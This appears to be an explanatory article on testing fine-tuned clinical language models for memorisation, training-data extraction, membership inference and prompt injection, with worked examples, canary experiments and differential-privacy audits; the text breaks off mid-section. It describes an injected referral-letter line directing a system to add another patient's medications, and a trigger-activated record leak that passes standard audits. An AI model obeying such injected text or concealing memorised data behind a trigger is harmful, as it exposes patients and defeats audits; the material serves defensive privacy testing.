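# Testing fine-tuned models for data leakage, memorisation and prompt injection before release

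## What is tested, and how a leak can happen

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Companies train these models on very large collections of text, and other organisations adapt them to narrower jobs by training them further on their own records. For example, a hospital might train a model on past consultations with real patients to turn consultation transcripts into summaries for the medical chart. Before release, the hospital has to find out whether the system can reveal one patient's information to someone who should not see it, and whether hostile text in the input can take control of what the system does.

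In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts the disclosure of protected health information (PHI), which is health information that identifies a person. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) gives medical record numbers as an example of a direct identifier and zip codes as an example of an indirect one. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also treats family relationships, treatment details and highly sensitive diagnoses as potentially sensitive, even where they fall outside the standard definition of PHI. A rare enough condition can also identify someone after every name and number has been removed, so a tester who counts only PHI will undercount leaks.

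### How a hospital adapts a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset. For the summary model, each training example would pair a transcript with the summary a clinician wrote from it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the clinician's summary more probable given the transcript. In continued pretraining, the model predicts the next token in raw text without task instructions, as in its original training, but the text is now clinical notes or medical literature. A hospital may do either or both, and private details can enter at either step.

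Adjusting billions of parameters takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on that corrects them, often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For example, LoRA can replace a parameter matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns by $W + BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer then trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Those are still more than enough to store a line from a discharge note, and a typical add-on has matrices like these in many layers of the model, so its small size is no reason to skip the tests.

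A model trained to predict text can store a single record because training adjusts its parameters to give more probability to every token in the training text, including details found in only one record. Most of the improvement comes from patterns that many records share, such as which doses go with which drugs. But suppose an invented patient's discharge note reads: "Agnes Thorburn, 67, retired ferry pilot, stopped lithium after a fall on 14 March." Other patients' notes don't help predict that date, so the model can predict it reliably only by storing something specific to her note. Each further pass over a small dataset pushes the parameters in that direction. *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* (MIT News, 2026) makes the same distinction between a model that draws on many patient records and one that draws on a single patient's.

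Some of what a model memorises is useful or harmless. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memorisation: beneficial, such as accurate recall of a clinical guideline; uninformative, such as a repeated disclaimer; and harmful, such as a patient's details. A raw count of repeated text includes all three.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Memorisation means that the model has stored something specific to a training record, whether or not anyone can get it out. It shows up as unusually high probability. The probability that a model continues a prompt $p$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ is the product of the probabilities of the separate tokens:

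$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the prompt is "Agnes Thorburn, 67, retired ferry pilot, stopped" and the rest of her sentence is eight tokens long. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.43 and will appear in about four out of ten samples. At 0.3 per token, the probability is about 0.00007, or once in 15,000 samples. That may still be far higher than the probability under a model that was not trained on her note. If so, the model has memorised the sentence, although few people would see it in the output.

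Extraction is the narrower event in which the model outputs information from a training record that the prompt did not contain. If a tester pastes in Agnes's whole note and asks the model to repeat it, a perfect copy shows only that the model can copy. A lucky guess is harder to rule out, because lithium is a common drug and "stopped lithium" is a common phrase. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a matched comparison, in which the tester runs the same procedure on similar text that was not in the training data and claims memorisation only when the training text scores higher than predictability can explain.

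With 99 such control notes, the tester counts how many score at least as high as Agnes's note, adds one, and divides by 100. If none do, the result is 0.01. A tester who reports memorisation only at that level will wrongly flag at most 1% of notes that were never in training. This limit holds only if the controls are like Agnes's note in source, format and length, and were absent from the training data. It also applies to one note at a time, so a tester who checks thousands of notes should expect some false alarms.

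Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The tester already has Agnes's full note, so the only thing leaked is that the note was in the training data. If the hospital trained the model only on psychiatric admissions, that fact alone reveals that she was a psychiatric patient.

*TRAP* (2026) treats the three ideas as the same comparison, between the model's probability for the sensitive tokens and some reference, with different decision rules. Membership inference sets a threshold on the score, while extraction looks at what the model generates. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that successful extraction implies the text was in the training data, but that extraction can fail even when the text was there. A failed attempt to extract Agnes's note may mean that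 the model never stored it, or that the tester used the wrong prompt. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models for memorisation research, therefore treats any such evaluation as a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

### Five routes into another patient's summary

Suppose the finished product summarises a visit by a different patient, Colin Pryce, and the summary includes the words "stopped lithium after a fall on 14 March". Mr Pryce has never taken lithium. When information about one patient appears in text written about another, it is called a cross-patient leak. The model may have memorised Agnes's note and reproduced it, but the words could also have got there in four other ways, each of which needs a different repair.

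The product may have fetched the details from the wrong chart. A patient's record is often too long to give to a model whole, so many clinical tools search it first. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) describes the usual sequence: a search engine looks through the patient's record for passages relevant to a query, the software puts those passages into the prompt, and the model writes from the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search reaches beyond Mr Pryce's record, Agnes's note can end up in the prompt, and the model may copy from it. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) describes this kind of copying in chest X-ray reporting, with devices and surgical history from one patient's report appearing in another's.

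Hospitals had wrong-chart errors long before language models. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff did not resuscitate because somebody had opened another patient's record and followed the order in it. Searching only the right chart doesn't fully prevent these errors, because the chart itself can contain another patient's record. An incident report in *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes a nurse who found another patient's electronic record attached to a patient's file after staff had given the wrong drugs. A model summarising that file would have received the wrong person's medication even if every access control had worked.

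An application can also leak data from another user's session. Software keeps recent data in a cache, a temporary store for quick reuse, and a fault there can expose one user's data to another. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* documents such a case from 2023. The company's servers shared a pool of connections to a cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next, unrelated request could receive it. Some users saw titles from other people's chat histories, and some subscribers' payment details may have been visible to others. The leak did not involve memorisation. Aroua and colleagues warn that weak separation between sessions in a clinical assistant shared by several staff could expose one patient's information during work on another.

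Or Mr Pryce may have said it himself. If Agnes is his aunt and he told the doctor about her fall, the transcript contains third-party information (facts about someone other than the patient, mentioned in the patient's consultation or chart), and the summary has either repeated it or wrongly recorded the fall as his.

Finally, the model may have made the sentence up and happened to be right about someone. If fifty of the hospital's patients stopped lithium after a fall, a calendar date picked at random would match at least one of them about one time in eight. Guesses are more likely to be right when the prompt contains hints, such as a name and an employer from which to build an email address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of inference from memorisation. It is often impossible to tell from the output alone which one occurred.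 The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists a case in which Meta's WhatsApp assistant gave a private individual's phone number to a user who had asked for a train company's contact details (OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025)). A number like that could come from training data or a search, or the model could have made it up.

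### Testing the model and testing the product

In a test of the model alone, the tester sends text straight to the model and examines the output. A test of the product covers everything a clinician would use: the search engine and its permissions, the session handling, the caches, the model and any filters on its output. Aroua and colleagues argue that healthcare privacy risks are "end-to-end system properties rather than model-only artifacts", and the five routes support this.

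Tests of the model alone can find records it stored in training. They can also catch invented details that happen to be true, though only a comparison with controls or with the training data can distinguish these from memorised text. A tester can give the model a transcript that mentions an aunt and see whether it repeats what the transcript says about her. Such tests cover only part of the wrong-chart route, because a tester can put Agnes's note into Mr Pryce's prompt and see whether the model copies it, but cannot learn whether the hospital's search engine would ever put it there. They cannot find session and cache faults, because the code that causes them is not running, so a hospital could pass every memorisation test and still release a product that leaks.

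Prompt injection can cause a leak through more than one of these routes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many such weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction, while in indirect prompt injection, a third party places it in a document that the model will read, such as a referral letter with a hidden line telling the system to add another patient's medication list. A test of the model can show whether it obeys the line, but whether this discloses anything depends on which records the product can access. If the product can open only Mr Pryce's chart, the instruction cannot make it retrieve Agnes's.

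Access also affects what a tester can find. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. With black-box access, the tester has little or no inside knowledge and works through the ordinary interface. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for everything in between. A tester who can read token probabilities can calculate that Agnes's sentence has a one-in-15,000 chance of appearing, whereas a tester who sees only finished text might sample for days without seeing it. White-box testing gives the more cautious estimate because it approximates the strongest attacker. A hospital that fine-tunes through a vendor's interface may not have white-box access to its own model.

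### The evidence a tester can collect

Several of these tests score each record or output, and the usual summary of how well a score works is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case outscores a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. If three training notes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three notes from outside the training data score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the training note scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing at random would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because the AUROC averages over all records, it can be near 0.5 even when the score identifies a few patients almost with certainty. Testers therefore often also report the share of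 training records they catch at a fixed, low false-alarm rate.

The table lists the main kinds of evidence. All come from observation except the last, differential privacy, which is a mathematical property of the training procedure. It does not cover a wrong chart or a faulty cache.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries: invented records planted in the training data | Does this training process store records of this kind, and how strongly? | Model |
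| Membership inference scores | Can somebody who holds a record tell that it was in the training data? | Model |
| Extraction attempts on real records | What can somebody with a given amount of prior knowledge get out? | Model |
| Audits of generated summaries, by people or by an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) | How often does another person's information appear in ordinary use? | Model or product |
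| Permission and session tests | Can the system fetch or return data from outside the current patient's chart? | Product |
| Attack success rate: the share of injection attempts that meet a stated criterion of success | How often does hostile text get the system to do what the attacker wants? | Model or product |
| Detector alerts: automated flags on outputs or internal states | Which cases should a person look at? | Model or product |
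| A differential privacy guarantee: a limit, written with the number epsilon, on how much one record can change a trained model | How much could any single record have affected the model, whatever the attack? | Training procedure |

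## Planted records and membership tests

Testers can't easily tell from real notes alone whether a model has memorised patients' details, because they don't know beforehand which notes it will memorise, and some matches between its output and the notes happen by chance. They therefore add invented patient notes, called canaries, to the training data, each containing a secret picked at random. After training, they check whether the model gives that secret a higher probability than the alternatives they could have picked.

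### Running the experiment

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its summary model stores record numbers. The tester writes 2,000 invented discharge notes in the format of the real ones and gives each a random six-digit number that can't be inferred from the rest of the note. The tester then randomly selects 1,000 notes for the training data and keeps the other 1,000 out as reference records. Because chance alone decides which notes the model is trained on, a consistent difference in results between the two groups must come from that training. With a real note such as Agnes Thorburn's, the tester has to find similar controls and may choose badly.

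The tester also decides how many copies of each canary to plant, then fine-tunes the model with the settings planned for release. Afterwards, the tester gives the model each note up to the record number and records the probability the model assigns to the correct number and whether the model writes it. The tester does the same with the reference notes.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the released model. The results then apply to that model, and the developer doesn't pay for another run, but the clinical product will have been trained on some invented patients. In the Google researchers' main experiments, canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, though a real audit could use fewer. Repeating the strangest canaries many times made the model worse at predicting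 ordinary text. The hospital could instead plant the canaries in a second model trained with the same settings and discard it after the test, but the results would then apply to the training process and not to the released model's exact parameters.

### Exposure

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the usual score for canaries in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). The tester lists every value the secret could have taken, sorts the list by the probability the model gives each value, and finds the true secret's place, or rank. With $|\mathcal{R}|$ for the number of candidates,

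$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

A six-digit record number has one million possible values, so if the true number ranks first, its exposure is $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or 19.9 bits. Exposure is 10 bits at rank 1,000 and 1 bit at rank 500,000, the median for a secret the model never saw. Each extra bit halves the number of candidates an attacker would have to try to find the right one.

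A canary can have high exposure by chance. About one in 1,000 secrets the model has never seen will reach 10 bits, so a tester with 1,000 canaries should expect about one such reading even if the model memorised none of them. The tester can use the reference records to estimate how many to expect in practice.

Exposure depends on the number of candidates in the list. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3 bits. The same score on the hospital's six-digit numbers would mean that the true number ranked 100th. Exposure also doesn't measure how often the model will output the secret. The true number may rank first among all six-digit numbers while the model nearly always writes "number not recorded". Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore measure recovery separately from exposure.

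### How many copies before a secret comes out

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used planted records, called canaries, to find how often a secret must appear in the fine-tuning data before someone can extract it. They built 800 canaries from passages containing an email address or phone number and inserted each 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They kept another 1,000 records out of the training data as references. The rest of the training data was 75,000 examples of three tasks: classifying news, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal details in a text. The last task trains the model to write out contact details, which makes privacy harder to protect.

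They fine-tuned four models of about one to two billion parameters with LoRA, three times each from different random starting points. One of them, VaultGemma-1B, had been pretrained with differential privacy, which protects the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data. The simulated attacker knew the text before the secret, gave it to the model and took the most likely continuation. An attempt succeeded if the secret appeared anywhere in the output.

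The table shows the average share of secrets extracted after ordinary training, training with gradient clipping, and training with differential privacy.

| Model and training | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, ordinary | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, clipping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 38.7% | 100% |
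| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, clipping | 0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 40.8% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B, clipping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| VaultGemma-1B, clipping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45.0% |
| All four, differential privacy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

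Each repetition level had used different canaries, so those with 50 copies might simply have been easier to extract. To check, Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 canaries in Gemma-2-2B at five repetition levels in separate runs. Extraction rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty, so repetition itself made the canaries easier to extract. Training made three passes over the data, so a canary with 50 copies appeared 150 times.

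How much a model leaks at a given number of copies depends on its training settings. In the paper's first set of runs, Gemma-3-1B leaked 1.1% of the secrets that appeared ten times. In the second set, the researchers chose the settings separately for each model, according to how well it did its tasks, and Gemma-3-1B leaked 93.6%. It also leaked about 30% of secrets that appeared only once, although that figure varied widely between runs. A hospital therefore can't rely on a number of copies that looked safe in another study. It has to run the test with its own settings and know how often its real notes repeat a detail.

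The arm with gradient clipping tests clipping as a defence. At each training step, every example in a batch contributes a gradient, and clipping scales down any gradient that exceeds a set limit. This limits how much an unusual record can change the model in one step, though its effect can still become large over many steps. Consistent with this, clipping delayed extraction in LLaMA and Gemma-2 but did not stop it at 50 copies. In Gemma-3, clipping was associated with more extraction at 50 copies. Clipping barely reduced task accuracy.

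In the last arm, the researchers trained with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and then adds random noise. With epsilon set to 5, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded, and sampling ten random continuations per canary also failed. The true success rate could still be slightly above zero, and a stronger attack might have recovered something.

### What differential privacy promises, and what it costs

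Differential privacy compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one record. A training procedure $A$ satisfies it if, for any set of possible outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta$$

Adding Agnes's note can therefore multiply the chance of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The maximum factor is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and about 148 when $\varepsilon$ is 5.

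Whether a factor of 148 protects a secret depends on how easy the secret is to guess without the model. A single guess at a random six-digit number has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. With epsilon at 5 and delta at one in 100,000, the values that Noor and colleagues used, the model can raise that chance to at most about one in 6,300. But someone who knows the year in which Agnes fell already has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date, and multiplying that by 148 gives a limit of 41%. For a drug that one patient in twenty takes, the limit is above 99%, so the proof gives no useful protection against someone guessing that a patient takes it.

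Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, turn this into a rule. For the case where delta is zero, an attacker who may list $m$ guesses will succeed with a probability of at most $\tau$ (for any $\tau$ up to one half) if the secret's min-entropy is at least

$$\varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2 (m / \tau)$$

Min-entropy measures, in bits, how unlikely the best single guess is to be right. With epsilon at 5, one guess and a tolerated risk of 1%, the secret needs at least 13.9 bits of min-entropy. The random record number has enough, at 19.9 bits, but the date has only 8.5. Many of the most sensitive facts in a chart, such as a common psychiatric drug or an HIV diagnosis, are even easier to guess.

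The guarantee in these experiments also covers only one training record, and a patient may have many. The simple rule multiplies epsilon by the number of records, so ten notes about Agnes turn an epsilon of 5 into 50. Che and colleagues prove that this rule is too pessimistic about copies, but the correction doesn't produce a useful limit at an epsilon this large. For a secret with 50 copies, the simple rule gives an epsilon of 250, which guarantees practically nothing. The zeros in the 50-copy column are therefore evidence only about the attacks the researchers tried, and the proof guarantees much weaker protection. A hospital that wants a guarantee for each patient has to treat all of that patient's notes as one record when it clips and adds noise, which usually reduces accuracy further.

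The loss of accuracy was already large. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma-2-2B fell from 86.5% accuracy to 73.8%, Gemma-3-1B from 74.6% to 58.0%, and LLaMA from 78.8% to 47.4%. VaultGemma fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about what random guessing among three answers would give. Part of the drop came from using the same training settings in every arm. In the separately tuned runs, Gemma-2-2B kept 79.2%, but LLaMA did no better. Loosening epsilon from 3 to 8 recovered little accuracy, with Gemma-2-2B rising only from 78.9% to 79.6%.

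Differential privacy reduced performance less in a study of clinical text. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label abnormalities in chest X-ray reports. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. Full fine-tuning scored about 0.96, LoRA without differential privacy scored 0.90, and LoRA with an epsilon of 10 scored 0.89, so most of the loss came from using LoRA.

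That result is weak evidence about a summary model. The largest model had 42 million parameters and chose among 14 labels, whereas a summary model has to write whole paragraphs and get rare details right. The researchers also didn't run a membership attack. Their noise formula has no term for the number of training steps, although privacy loss builds up with every step, so the stated epsilon would need checking before anyone relied on it.

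### Membership inference as a test

The crudest score for a membership test is the probability the model gives the note, but predictable notes score well whether or not they were in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues correct for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning:

$$s = \log P_{\text{after}}(\text{note}) - \log P_{\text{before}}(\text{note})$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of Agnes's note by 60. That alone proves little, because learning the hospital's style makes every note in that style more probable. If the log-probabilities of the reference notes rise by 35 on average and rarely by more than 50, a rise of 60 is good evidence that her note was in the training data.

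*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) gets a stronger signal by looking only at the places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Places where it predicts the right word reveal little, because the model usually predicted that word before fine-tuning too. At the other places, training on the note may have raised the probability of the right word without making it the top prediction. The score is the sum of the rises in the right word's log-probability at those places, divided by the sum of the falls. If the log-probability rises by 1.2 and 0.8 at two places and falls by 0.4 at a third, the score is 2.0 / 0.4 = 5.

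The choice of attack and the training method both affect how much leakage a test finds. On GPT-2, a small, older model, fully fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, an attack using this score identified 66.3% of the training passages at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the previous best attack identified 17.5%. An auditor with only the older attack would have found about a quarter as many passages. On news text, the new attack identified 82.6% of training passages after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA, barely above chance. For the larger Llama-2-7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. LoRA therefore reduces the risk, but less in the larger model. Every model in the extraction table above used LoRA.

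Few people outside research seem to have used membership inference attacks on language models so far, according to JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks*. Their main use for a hospital is to detect that training has left a trace in the model, which they can do long before any secret appears in the output.

These tests are much worse at predicting which secrets will appear. Noor and colleagues examined 19,200 cases from ordinary and clipped training, in which 3,613 secrets were extracted. The model's loss, which is low when a text is probable, and exposure each predicted extraction with an AUROC of 0.69. Window-Based Comparison, a recent membership attack that looks for local traces of memorisation, reached only 0.54. A hospital that used it to decide which notes to remove would do little better than picking notes at random.

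The paper contrasts that 0.54 with values above 0.96 when the same attack separated planted records from references, but those higher values come from the separately tuned runs. In the runs that produced the 0.54, the attack separated planted from reference records with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.74. The contrast is therefore less stark than it looks, because the attack had little membership signal to use in those runs.

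Che and colleagues prove that one training procedure can make a model memorise a record nobody can extract, and that another can let an attacker extract a record in full while every score based on the record's own token probabilities looks normal. In the second case, the model outputs the record only after a reserved trigger, a prompt that an ordinary audit would never try. They also built an example of the second case from a model with billions of parameters, recovered the text word for word from one prompt, and found that the model passed the standard audits. Planting a record this way requires control of the training run or the way the model is served, so it should worry a hospital mainly if it doesn't trust the supplier that does its fine-tuning.

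### From an attack to a bound on epsilon

The definition of differential privacy turns the success of a membership attack into a number that testers can compare with a claimed epsilon. Let $O$ be all the trained models for which the attacker would say "Agnes's note was in the data". If the note really was in the data, the chance of landing in $O$ is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the chance is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$, and therefore

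$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If the attack flags 40% of the planted records and 1% of the reference records, and delta is negligible, epsilon is at least ln 40, or about 3.7.

That figure assumes the two rates are exact. Suppose the tester flagged 400 of 1,000 planted records and 10 of 1,000 reference records. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate might be as low as 37% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%, which lowers the bound to 3.0. With the same rates but only 100 records in each group, the bound falls to about 1.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false positives, so adding reference records helps more than adding planted records. The tester also has to fix the threshold beforehand, because trying many thresholds and reporting the best one inflates the result unless the calculation corrects for it.

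A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on leakage, because it covers every possible attack and record. An audit gives a lower bound, because one successful attack shows that at least that much leaks, and a better attack might show more. If a supplier claims an epsilon of 2 and the audit finds a lower bound of 3, something is wrong with the supplier's proof or code. If the audit finds 0.5, the claim may be true, or the attack may be weak. For a model with no proof, the audit only measures how well one attack worked, and there is no upper bound to compare the result with.

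### Auditing in a single training run

The confidence limits above assume that each canary is a separate trial, but canaries in one training run share a model and can affect each other. The traditional solution is to retrain the model many times, adding or leaving out one canary each time. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, note that this can take thousands of runs, which is too expensive for a hospital to do with a large language model.

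Steinke and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2023. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in a single training run. After training, the auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and skips the rest. The odds that a canary was included start out even, and with delta at zero the model can shift them by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If 95 of 100 guesses are right, the odds of a correct guess are 19 to 1, so epsilon is at least ln 19, or about 2.9, again before allowing for confidence limits.

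Auditing with one training run yields weaker lower bounds on epsilon than auditing with many. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall in *Let's Ask Gauss*, using an image classifier with a proved epsilon of 8. Steinke's method gave a lower bound of 3.3, and Mahloujifar and colleagues' 2025 method gave 4.7. Both reduce each canary's score to a guess of "in" or "out". Agrawal and colleagues got 6.7 by keeping the scores, treating them as two overlapping bell curves, one for canaries in the training data and one for those left out, and calculating epsilon from the distance between the curves.

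They then introduced three programming mistakes and left the claimed epsilon at 8. An audit catches a mistake if its lower bound on epsilon exceeds 8.

| Mistake in the training code | True epsilon | Steinke's method | Mahloujifar's method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
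| Examples sampled at twice the stated rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Steinke's method missed all three mistakes, including one that raised the true epsilon to 22. The bell-curve method caught all three, but it assumes the scores follow a bell curve and needs the noisy updates from every training step. A hospital that fine-tunes through a vendor's interface doesn't see those updates, so it would have to ask the vendor to run the audit. The experiments used a small image model, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models.

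### Stronger canaries, and audits of synthetic data

A weak canary, like a weak attack, can make a leaky model look safe. An ideal canary is unusual enough to leave a clear trace but ordinary enough for the model to learn. Strings of random tokens are highly unusual, but a small LoRA add-on may be unable to store them. Mitchell and colleagues tried to balance the two requirements by having a language model write canaries at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. At a temperature of 0.8, their model wrote believable company emails about late propane deliveries, but by 3 the text was close to gibberish in several alphabets.

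Researchers fine-tuned Gemma3 12B on the Enron emails, a public set of real company mail, with 3,000 canaries (planted records) in the training data and another 3,000 held out. Membership tests most easily detected the strange text of canaries generated at high temperatures. For reconstruction, where the attacker supplies a canary's first 50 tokens and the model has to produce the next ten, temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best. A tester who wants to measure both risks therefore needs canaries generated at more than one temperature. In a smaller model, the best temperature for membership tests also rose with the size of the LoRA adapter, so the choice of canary depends on the training settings.

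In one test, the choice of canary determined whether the audit detected a leak. The researchers trained the smaller model with so little noise that the formal privacy guarantee was meaningless. They set the detection threshold at a true positive rate of 75% with a false positive rate of 25%, which corresponds to an epsilon of at least ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the machine-written canaries reached that threshold, so an auditor using random tokens, real held-out emails or any of the other standard types would have missed the leak.

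Some hospitals may prefer to keep the fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic notes it has written. Mitchell and colleagues also tested this approach by having the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, training a second model on them, and running the membership test on the second model. A canary can slightly shift the wording of the synthetic emails without appearing in any of them, and training a model on the whole collection adds up those shifts.

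At a 1% false-alarm rate, the second model revealed 32.7% of the canaries written at a temperature of 2 and planted ten times. An older method that counts pairs of neighbouring tokens found 1.5%. With three copies of each canary, the second model's figure dropped to 2.4%. For real emails planted ten times, it was 12.3%. Releasing only synthetic text leaked much less than releasing the model, but a hospital can't assume synthetic text is safe, particularly for details repeated across many notes. The researchers call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private.

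### From planted records to real ones

These tests all use records that the tester designed. Schwarzschild and colleagues show how much that design can matter, and their result bears directly on medical summaries. They trained models to turn rough emails into finished ones that included a four-digit code. Some of the rough emails in the training data also showed the code, and others had it blanked out. When the code was visible in training, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it once the testers hid it, even after many repetitions. When the code was hidden in training, the model could get it right only by storing it with the sender's details, and recall could become reliable.

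Both situations arise when training a summary model. If Agnes tells the doctor the date of her fall and the doctor puts it in the summary, the model can copy it from the transcript. If the doctor adds the date from an old letter, it isn't in the transcript and the model has to memorise it. The hospital should plant canaries of both kinds, because those with the secret in both the transcript and the summary will understate the risk to details that doctors add, while those with it only in the summary will overstate the risk to details that patients say aloud. It should also test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by a different value, since a model that writes out the replacement is copying. These experiments cover only training in which the model learns to predict the answer. In continued pretraining it learns to predict the clinical notes themselves, so having a secret in the text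 may not protect it from being memorised.

Test results also depend on what else is in the training data. In one small model, canaries with two copies scored well above chance when other canaries had up to 64 copies, but at chance when every canary had two. The two datasets also had different total numbers of canaries, so the cause is uncertain. Timing mattered too, as a few copies late in training could leave a stronger trace than many more copies early on.

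Canaries may therefore suggest more risk than a typical patient faces. Dagréou and colleagues found that, at a 5% false alarm rate, a one-run audit of image models caught 31% of specially designed canaries but only 5% of ordinary training images, no better than chance. Canaries can also understate the risk to an unusual patient. If staff have copied the account of Agnes's fall into forty later notes, each worded a little differently, and her brother's chart mentions it too, no canary in the test resembles her record. The tester has to try to extract her actual record to find out whether the model leaks it.

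## Extracting real patient records from fine-tuned models

Testers usually check whether a model reveals a real record with the true-prefix test, in which they enter the beginning of the record and see whether the model supplies the rest. For Agnes Thorburn's note, the tester could enter "Agnes Thorburn, 67, retired ferry pilot, stopped" and check whether the model continues with "lithium after a fall on 14 March". To test for a name, the tester enters the text just before it, often 50 tokens, and checks whether the name follows.

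The prompt must leave out the information the tester is looking for, and the tester needs a control to rule out lucky guesses. The easiest control to get is the base model, which is the model before the hospital fine-tuned it. Unless the notes were already public, the base model was not trained on them, so anything it gets right is either a guess or copied from the prompt.

### One answer or many

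Most testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This test takes little compute and is repeatable, because the same prompt always gives the same answer, but it can miss text the model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. Given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, the model with greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens, then picked a wrong token because it ranked the correct one second, and did not return to the passage. When the model instead sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole 50-token continuation.

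An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of producing the text, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

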